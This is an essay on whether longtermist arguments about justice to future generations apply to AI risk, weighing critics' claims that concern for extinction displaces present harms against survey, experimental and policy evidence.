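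Powerlessness can matter even when nobody has caused it. Nobody is oppressing a baby whose parents have died, but its helplessness gives whoever finds it a strong reason to act. MacAskill imagines that people discover Atlantis, an undersea civilisation, and learn that the waste they dump in the ocean poisons its citizens. Nobody set out to oppress the Atlanteans, but it would be outrageous to keep dumping waste just because they cannot complain.

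Once people know about the poison, their relation to Atlantis also starts to resemble the kind critics have in mind. The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination, roughly, as the power to interfere with others without having to answer to them. People who keep dumping the poison have that power over the Atlanteans, and living people have it over future generations. With AI, some of the beneficiaries can even be identified. A company that trains a dangerous model collects the profits now, and if the model later helps a government impose a lasting tyranny, other people will suffer under it. A critic who objects to powerful people profiting at the expense of those who cannot stop them has reason to object here too. "Powerless" is still more accurate than "disenfranchised", which suggests that someone has withheld a vote future people could have had.

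The charge of misusing the language of justice is harder to answer when it concerns the argument's last step, which puts future people first because of how many of them there are or how much each could lose. The civil rights movement did not argue this way. Black Americans were a minority, and their claim to vote did not depend on their numbers.

Setting priorities by their effects on the far future can also lead to conclusions far removed from civil rights. Crary and Torres both cite Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which reasoned that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate more and so do more to shape the future. Crary reports that Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally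 put worse-off countries first. His reasoning comes from ranking present lives by their distant effects, not from the claim that future people are powerless. A defender of the argument can refuse to rank lives that way, but then needs to explain why it is acceptable to use the same kind of calculation to rank an AI safety project above feeding the hungry.

### A cause that makes no demands

A union of data workers can demand higher pay, reject a bad offer and denounce a company that claims to speak for its members. The unborn can do none of this, so a rich donor can take up their cause and decide what it requires, and nobody can remove the donor as their representative.

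Marx (2022), in *Elon Musk’s useful philosopher*, notes that although MacAskill talks about civil rights, he relies on philanthropy to protect future people. MacAskill writes that solving climate change requires companies like Shell to go out of business, but he recommends donating to effective non-profits and doesn't mention nationalising such companies. Marx concludes that the wealthy can keep their fortunes, give some of the money away and seem to be improving the world without any threat to their power. In a Current Affairs interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Torres similarly said that plutocrats are drawn to philosophies that promote voluntary charity over redistributing political power. In the earlier essay, Torres says longtermism tells rich people "exactly what they want to hear", because it excuses them from worrying much about poverty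 and praises them for focusing on something more important.

Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach apply this to AI in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022). They imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that could do harm in the short term and might one day wipe out humanity. Regulating the short-term harms would cut into profits, so the billionaire pays to promote thinkers who worry about extinction. The public then assumes that someone is dealing with the extinction risk and tolerates the short-term harms. Kaspersen and Wallach think it is no coincidence that institutes studying AI's existential risks get much of their funding from billionaires who are also developing AI. They fear that longtermism will become a "Trojan horse" for vested interests, though they do not doubt the good intentions of philosophers like MacAskill.

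This research does have wealthy backers. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, as a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and a major donor to its Oxford counterpart, the Future of Humanity Institute. But the imagined billionaire's motive is only one explanation for such gifts, since anyone who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone has a reason to fund research into preventing it. Nor can we tell from who the donors are whether the research draws attention away from present harms.

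Some demands made on behalf of the unborn would burden the powerful far more than others. A grant for safety research costs an AI company very little, while a ban on its next model could cost it a great deal. In remarks quoted by Carnegie Council, MacAskill himself suggested that the United Nations might help regulate or slow some areas of AI worldwide. The advocacy groups that sued five AI companies in November 2026 asked for more than that, partly because of the danger to humanity, and few demands would take more power from the people who run those companies.

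Still, restraining the powerful does not by itself give anyone else a say. If a court stops a company from training a model, the workers who label its data gain no influence over their pay, and people whose benefits an automated system has cut off gain no right of appeal. The suffrage movement sought power for women themselves, whereas a movement on behalf of the unborn can hope to change what the powerful do but cannot transfer their power to the unborn. It could seek power for living people who might use it well for posterity, but that would be a further demand, which the future-generations argument does not require.

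A speaker's motives do not determine whether an argument is sound. If a tobacco company paid for research on asbestos to distract people from cigarettes, asbestos would still be dangerous. Some critics make the same point about future generations. *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a blog essay that shares its title with MacAskill's book, warns that the language of obligations to future generations can be used to excuse delaying justice for poor communities that already live with pollution, but adds that this is not an argument against the obligation.

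Motives do matter, however, when deciding whom to believe about the risk. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, so outsiders have to rely partly on people with a stake in the answer. An executive may gain from making a product sound powerful enough to end the world, or from making it sound safe. The premises about risk therefore need support from people who would not profit if others accepted them. The reasoning about justice doesn't need this support, because anyone can check it without knowing who proposed it.

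### Worlds that have already ended

Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, quotes the Indigenous political theorist Nick Estes as saying that "Indigenous people are post-apocalyptic". The remark is close to literally true. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics of diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the Indigenous population of the Americas. In *The End of the World, for Whom?*, a member of the climate justice movement writes of family and colleagues who "have grown up out of these shattered post-apocalyptic worlds", and says that fear of a coming apocalypse only reminds them how forgotten they are.

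Some early writing on existential risk seems callous beside such losses. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom, who coined the term, as calling even the worst catastrophes in history "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, two other critics, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, object to the assumption that genocides matter less than mass extinctions.

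Mitchell and Chaudhury go further, arguing that many writers on the end of the world want to restore existing power structures afterwards and treat Black and Indigenous people as instruments for doing so. One of their examples is a 2008 chapter in which the economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers" so that humanity could start again after a catastrophe. They would need to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was time to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury say that Hanson "quite literally" suggests imprisoning and enslaving these people. In *Bizarre Accusations*, Hanson replies that he meant to hire them with their consent and did not much care about their race.

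Hanson's reading is more natural, because his chapter mentions no force and suggests that people might take turns in the refuge. His plan is still open to the milder criticism that the foragers' way of life matters to it mainly as a route back to a society like his own. The survivors would begin with hunting and gathering because a hundred people cannot support anything more complicated, and would consider returning to industry once there were enough of them.

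A defender of the future-generations argument can accept the history of colonisation, because that history doesn't make a future catastrophe less likely or less bad. An AI system that killed everyone would also kill the descendants of colonised peoples. But the history counts against treating it as obvious that the unborn have the first claim of justice, because people whose grandparents lost their land are alive, can say what they are owed and already have a claim to repair.

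The history also raises a problem for anyone who wants to protect humanity's prospects as well as its survival, because somebody has to decide which prospects count. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note the criticism that most people alive today would probably not want the futures Bostrom calls desirable, which draw heavily on the hope of transcending human nature. If the prospects worth protecting are endless growth and expansion into space, a people that wants neither may find its own idea of a good future left out.

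Davidson defends warnings about the end of the world when they come "from below", from people so excluded from the existing order that only its end could free them. In a story by W. E. B. Du Bois, a comet destroys New York and gives a Black man named Jim choices he never had, such as eating in a hotel that segregation had closed to him. Davidson criticizes warnings "from above", by people who already have choices, because such warnings can make a choice look like a necessity. His example is Silicon Valley billionaires who say that the only way to survive dangers such as nuclear war and misaligned AI is to escape to bunkers or space colonies.

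Davidson's distinction helps in judging the political effects of warnings about AI. An executive who says that superintelligence might kill everyone, and that the company must therefore build it before a rival does, hides the option of not building it. A former employee who gives the same probability of extinction and calls for a halt draws attention to that option. But the distinction cannot be used to determine whether that probability is right.

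### How far the climate precedent reaches

People spoke of justice to future generations long before longtermism had a name. The UN's 1992 climate convention asks states to protect the climate, on the basis of equity, for "present and future generations of humankind". The Philippine ruling in *Oposa v. Factoran*, the children's case against logging licences, came a year later. Effective altruism, the movement from which longtermism grew, emerged about two decades after that. The UN's more recent statements are less independent evidence. Kaspersen and Wallach complain that longtermism runs through *Our Common Agenda*, a plan by Secretary-General António Guterres, and MacAskill has answered questions about his involvement in writing it.

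Several critics use this older language. In *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, the philosopher Rupert Read wants people to plan for the seventh generation and even the seven-hundred-and-seventy-seventh. The seventh generation is a traditional measure of responsibility in the Iroquois Confederacy, so Indigenous people were thinking about distant descendants well before Oxford philosophers were. Read rejects longtermism because it gives priority to humanity's supposed potential to become post-human or colonise space.

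So longtermists are not the only people concerned with justice to future generations, and they did not need to take the idea from another movement. A defender who appeals to this history must give up MacAskill's suggestion that longtermism is a new extension of earlier movements, as Crary says. But the history also provides a precedent that critics of present AI harms may already accept, since many of them support climate justice.

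The precedent depends on there being people to suffer. Schmidt and Barrett point out that 20–35% of the carbon dioxide people emit today can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. A farmer whose crops fail in 2500 because of that carbon dioxide will be a real person with a real loss, even if the non-identity problem makes it hard to say that the emissions made her worse off. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* quotes Read and Torres, who describe long-term thinking as recognising that "there probably will be people long into the future" whose lives depend partly on what is done today. That is a reason to leave those people a decent world, but it doesn't imply that there must be such people.

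Some AI catastrophes fit this pattern well. People born under a permanent tyranny, or into the ruins after a collapse, would live with the consequences of present decisions much as the farmer does. The companies and countries that took the risk would have had most of the benefit, as the heaviest users of fossil fuels have. If AI is likely enough to cause such outcomes, a critic who supports the farmer's claim would find it hard to dismiss the claims of people born after them.

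The climate precedent does not fit extinction, because nobody would live with the damage after the last generation, and it does not help decide whether people who never exist can be wronged. Climate campaigners have seldom needed to answer that question, because they can point to a child in Bangladesh whose home is flooding now and to children who will lose their homes there later, and the same cuts in emissions would help both.

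Longtermists' ranking of risks makes the comparison with climate justice more awkward still. According to Current Affairs, Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000, a hundredth of his estimate for AI. Ord accepts that warming could be terrible, but thinks that typical scenarios would leave humanity's potential intact because enough people would survive to recover. Climate justice concerns the claims of those survivors. Someone who cites it as a precedent, but ranks AI higher because people would survive warming, must justify that ranking by something other than justice to those survivors.

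## Whether concern for future people displaces present claims

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire et al., 2024) quotes Toby Ord's claim that neglecting the long-term future favours "a tiny minority of humans over the overwhelming majority yet to be born". On this view, the favoured minority includes a woman whose benefits an automated system has wrongly stopped. Critics fear that this kind of reasoning will erase her claim. They may mean that future people are so numerous that their claims would always outweigh hers in principle, or that talk of extinction is already drawing attention, money and legal protection away from people whom AI harms now. The first objection could be right even if talk of extinction has no such effect.

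### Losing every comparison

Crary complains that longtermists take the number of prospective people to "drown out current moral problems". The philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer, in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, develops this into the Far-Future Priority Objection. She argues that if people put the far future first whenever they have resources to spend, those most in need today will lose every time, and the losses will add up to systematic neglect. She cites estimates by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of how many lives a $100 donation would save or add.

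| Use of $100 | Lives saved or added | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| Insecticide-treated bednets in malaria zones | 0.025 | 1 |
| Deflecting asteroids | About 300,000 | 12 million times as many |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 8 billion times as many |
| Preventing an AI takeover | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as many |

Correcting these numbers, which are open to doubt, would do little to strengthen the claims of people who need bednets. Even if the figure for AI were a billion times too high, $100 spent on AI would still add 1,000 lives, 40,000 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets would save.

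Every budget disappoints someone, and losing out once is not necessarily an injustice. But a family in a malaria zone that loses out every time, always for the same reason, is in much the same position as Bengtson's religious minority, which votes in every election and never wins.

On the figures above, the value of further AI safety work would have to fall 40-trillion-fold before bednets received any money, and work on pandemics and asteroids would still take priority over them. This makes it hard to rely on diminishing returns to correct the problem, as a longtermist might, even if each extra dollar for AI safety does less good than the one before.

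The priority given to future people could also outlast the present generation. Some people alive in 2100 will be poor or mistreated, and if many more lives still lie ahead, the same calculation will put them second too. A defender can reply that the danger from AI is temporary, so only one or two generations need to make the sacrifice. That may be true, but the table ranks two other causes above bednets by the same calculation, and there will probably always be some threat to the far future that a little more money could reduce.

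Hupfer thinks a consistent longtermist may have to accept that concern for future people displaces present claims, though many people find this counterintuitive. MacAskill denies that longtermism means sacrificing the present, but according to Jecker and colleagues, he concedes that it supports moving resources away from problems such as global poverty.

A longtermist who accepts this might add that giving money to one cause does not harm those who would have benefited from another. Hupfer replies by imagining a law that does not mention Group X but gradually diverts resources from it to its neighbours in Group Y, who may be better off. After ten years Group X is much worse off, and she thinks one could reasonably say the law has seriously harmed it, although no single decision did.

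Her analogy is most convincing when the people who lose had a right to what they lost. If an appeals office closes for lack of staff, a woman entitled to benefits loses something the state owes her, and it makes little difference to her that the money went to a good cause. It is less clear that a donor harms a stranger by giving elsewhere this year.

Hupfer argues that appealing to harm cannot save longtermism. If causing serious harm is always wrong, then repeatedly preferring the far future is wrong, and longtermism fails. If high enough stakes can justify the harm, the stakes will always be high enough, since there could be tens of trillions of future lives. The second half of this dilemma assumes that claims can be added together. Someone who rejects this assumption can say that only an individual's comparably serious claim justifies the harm, but then the number of future people no longer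 gives them priority.

A government could instead cap the share of its budget that goes to the far future. If the cap were a tenth, living people would compete only with one another for the other nine tenths. But the figure is hard to justify, because on the longtermist's calculation the first dollar above the cap would do vastly more good than any dollar spent on the living. Anyone who fully trusts that calculation has no reason to stop at the cap.

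A finance minister who thinks that either the longtermist or the critic could be right does have a reason to split the money between their priorities rather than commit it all to one moral theory. This would not satisfy Hupfer, who is looking for a principle that sometimes puts living people first without abandoning longtermism's basic tenets, and who rejects several candidates. But a government does not have to be longtermist, so it need not meet her condition. The reserved tenth would also protect future people from voters who would otherwise give them nothing.

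Exempting some present claims from trade-offs better addresses the critic's original complaint. The woman who lost her benefits is asking for an appeal the law promises her, not competing for a grant. On this view, a government must respect certain rights, such as the rights to a fair hearing and to freedom from discrimination, before it may weigh future people against living ones in spending what is left. Such limits would also rule out the most alarming conclusion critics draw from strong longtermism. Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity*, point out that strong longtermism, taken to the extreme, could permit or even require people to neglect, harm or destroy much of present humanity for the sake of enough future people.

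Protecting rights costs money too, so the list of protected rights has to be fairly short to leave money for other purposes. A family's need for a bednet may not be on the list, because nobody has violated the family's rights. The right not to be killed surely belongs there, so preventing an AI catastrophe for the sake of people now alive would compete with fair hearings for the protected money. The approach prevents headcounts from overriding rights, but it does not rank one right against another. It also limits what the future-generations argument can establish, since future people's claims could come first only in dividing the remaining money.

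### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Hupfer's objection concerns what would happen if people acted on longtermism consistently. Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and her four co-authors argue that warnings of extinction already divert attention from immediate threats. They compare those who give such warnings to the hare in a Buddhist tale who feels a fruit fall on its head, decides the earth is ending and starts a stampede. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short statement of their case, they write that this catastrophizing "sells too well". Misinformation, threats to privacy and the displacement of human creative work all seem trivial compared with human extinction.

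They are also concerned about who shapes the discussion of AI ethics. They cite Stanford's AI Index, which reported that authors with industry ties produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics between 2014 and 2022. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines found that the United States and Britain had produced more than a third of them, while African and South American countries were missing. This is good evidence that companies and rich countries have too much influence over the discussion. It is weaker evidence that concern for future people diverts attention from present claims, because a company's researchers can write about bias as easily as about extinction.

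Politicians do not always follow the most dramatic warnings either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The paper argues that neither a focus on apocalyptic risks nor a focus on immediate harms adequately captures what AI may do to the Global South, and gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya that began before large language models existed. Policymakers could therefore overlook Kenyans whichever of these concerns they put first.

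In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". His title refers to the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they admit many patients who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending home one who is would be much worse. Price argues that *Nature* had nothing like the expertise needed to dismiss the concerns of leading AI scientists.

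Price illustrates the rule with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman put the actual risk nearer one in 100. For a technology that might kill eight billion people, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 even if progress is slow. That is 100,000 times the aviation rate, although the forecast covers many years and includes disasters far short of extinction.

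Price gives a strong reason not to tell people to stop discussing extinction. But the harms AI already causes easily meet his standard for when a danger deserves attention, since their probability is 100%. He agrees that both kinds of risk matter and that money and time are limited, and he thinks a community that works on both risks will waste less. Researchers can separately test whether warnings of extinction make people care less about other harms.

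### What surveys and experiments have found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

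Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, such readers rated that impact slightly higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Participants in every group in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

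This is the best direct evidence on the question, and it counts against the simplest version of the diversion claim. However, the main rating scales let participants give every danger a high score, whereas editors have to choose which dangers to put on the front page. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with the months of coverage that followed the resignations and warnings of 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People could remain just as worried about biased software while the institutions that might deal with it turn to other problems.

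A related suspicion is that people who care about the distant future care less about people alive today. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, examined this in six studies, five of them new, with 4,032 participants. They counted people as longtermists if they scored at least 75 out of 100 on a questionnaire about influencing life 1,000 years from now, and as high or higher for more distant periods. About a quarter qualified. Participants also sorted people, animals and other entities into circles according to how much moral concern they thought each deserved.

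Longtermists showed more concern than everyone else for both future and present people. Averaged over the six studies, the difference for present entities was 0.37 standard deviations, so a typical longtermist scored higher than about 64% of everyone else. One of the six found no significant difference for the present. Even longtermists ranked future people below strangers, minorities and other present outsiders, and below nature. In a separate survey of 784 Americans, Law, Syropoulos and Young (2023) found that longtermists also strongly supported environmental policies, including climate justice for minority groups now alive.

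These results make it hard to accuse people with longtermist beliefs of indifference to people alive today. They are weaker evidence about the movement's leaders and donors, because the participants were ordinary people recruited online who scored highly on a questionnaire. Syropoulos and colleagues also never made anyone choose between present and future people, and they acknowledge that longtermists might put the future first if they had to choose.

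In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between present and future lives, in six studies with 5,095 Americans. In the first, 246 participants repeatedly chose between saving one person now, with certainty, and trying to save ten people living between 100 and 100,000 years from now, with a chance of success that varied from 0% to 100%. At a 10% chance, the two options save the same number of lives on average. The further away the future group was, the more certainty participants wanted before choosing it. In an example Law and colleagues use to explain their method, a participant switches to the future group at about 75%, and so treats 7.5 expected future lives as worth one life today.

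Most people are therefore inclined to favour present people over future ones, the opposite of what critics fear. In *Moral Future-Thinking*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) also found this bias in five studies with 1,652 participants. But the bias may not be fixed. The later experiments on saving lives suggested that feeling more certain of helping future people makes people care more about them, rather than the reverse. Someone who came to believe that a safety programme would almost surely prevent extinction might then choose it over helping a person today.

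Favouring the living is also compatible with caring about people centuries away. In Good Good Good's *New study*, Law and Syropoulos describe two surveys of American adults, with 1,000 respondents in total. In the first, respondents on average extended some moral concern to people about 28 generations ahead, or roughly 700 years, and thought governments should consider about 17 generations when making policy. In the second, a different group guessed that the average American's moral concern extends about 21 generations. These results don't show how much a respondent would take from a living person to help someone in the twenty-eighth generation.

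### Money, the EU's timetable and a lawsuit

In an article for Carnegie Council, Kaspersen and Wallach warn that billionaires fund much of the research on existential risk, and that it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to fund research into profitable applications that harm society today. Jecker and colleagues mention the $10 million that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute to start research on AI's existential risk. To show displacement, though, one would have to compare yearly totals for both kinds of work and find that donors had moved money from present harms to existential risk. Musk's gift took money from a legal aid clinic, for example, only if he would otherwise have funded the clinic. The totals would also be hard to compile, because research into why a model produced a particular answer could help both a rejected job applicant and someone trying to prevent a catastrophe.

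The European Union's AI Act at first looks like a clear case of concern for future people displacing present claims. Its duties for high-risk systems cover software that sorts job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits, two central examples of how AI harms people now. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The European Commission, meanwhile, gained the power on 2 August 2026 to inspect general-purpose models, including the most capable ones, and to fine the companies that make them.

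When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and that applying the rules without them would raise costs. Neither reason concerned extinction. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on a date legislators had set in 2024, so the EU did not bring them forward at the expense of the delayed duties. The amendment that postponed those duties also banned AI apps that make fake nude images of people without their consent, which is a present harm. A rejected applicant has still lost sixteen months of protection, but on the public record the causes were unfinished standards and worries about the cost to business. Anyone who blames fear of catastrophe needs evidence that it influenced the decision.

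The November 2026 lawsuit against five AI companies is evidence against such displacement, because fear of catastrophe has given Public Citizen and other critics of the industry another argument to use in court. It is less certain that the suit will help people whom AI harms today. A freeze on new models would leave existing hiring software running, and lawyers working on the case have less time for benefits appeals. The suit also does not need the future-generations argument, since a danger to humanity threatens everyone now alive.

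### Serving the living and their descendants together

Law, Syropoulos and Earp propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that would consider future risks and present needs together, draw on several ethical traditions and make fairness to both groups a condition of developing AI. Jecker and colleagues similarly propose a "wide-angle lens". They would take extinction seriously but also ask whether the move to societies centred on AI is fair to groups that have historically lost out. Both proposals would improve a debate in which each side tells the other to wait, but neither includes guidance for officials who cannot help both present and future people.

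The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a more definite method in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He calls the complaint that attention to future risks takes attention from current harms "wrong on every level". He says advocacy for one cause may help or hinder another, and only evidence can show which. He recommends studying what he calls the technological horizon, the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from present technology and institutions. Within it, he says, researchers should ask what dangers and opportunities would follow if today's systems acquired certain plausible new abilities, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out.

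Lazar's example is AI agents that carry out long tasks without supervision. A few large platform companies already have great power over their users, and capable agents could concentrate that power further. Researchers can identify this danger, and designers can try to reduce it, even if no one knows whether such agents will become common. Lazar applies the same approach to more radical systems. He thinks a company already endangers democracy if it says it is building a safe superintelligence but has not considered how citizens would control it, because a safe system can still take decisions away from people.

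Lazar also argues that foresight has already reduced present harms. Researchers showed early on that machine learning would discriminate if people applied it carelessly to decisions about others. They proposed remedies and opposed the worst systems, and he believes this made discrimination less severe than one might have feared. The benefit is hard to measure, since nobody can count the biased decisions that never happened. But if he is right, foresight has helped some living job applicants, though critics expect such work to neglect people like them.

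Foresight of this kind mostly concerns the next decade or so, so most of the people it affects are already alive. It does much less for someone who has already been harmed. A regulator with twenty inspectors may find that some audits help both to address past harm and to prevent future harm, since a company that cannot explain what its software did is a problem for a rejected applicant and for anyone worried about losing control of AI. Other work serves only one purpose. Compensating people who were wrongly refused benefits does not prevent a catastrophe, and research on controlling machines that nobody has built yet does not help someone who cannot pay this month's rent. Slowing AI down could also force a choice if it delayed a treatment that a sick person needs now. The conflict is hardest to avoid with projects that would help only people born after everyone now alive has died, because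 the living would pay for them and get nothing back.
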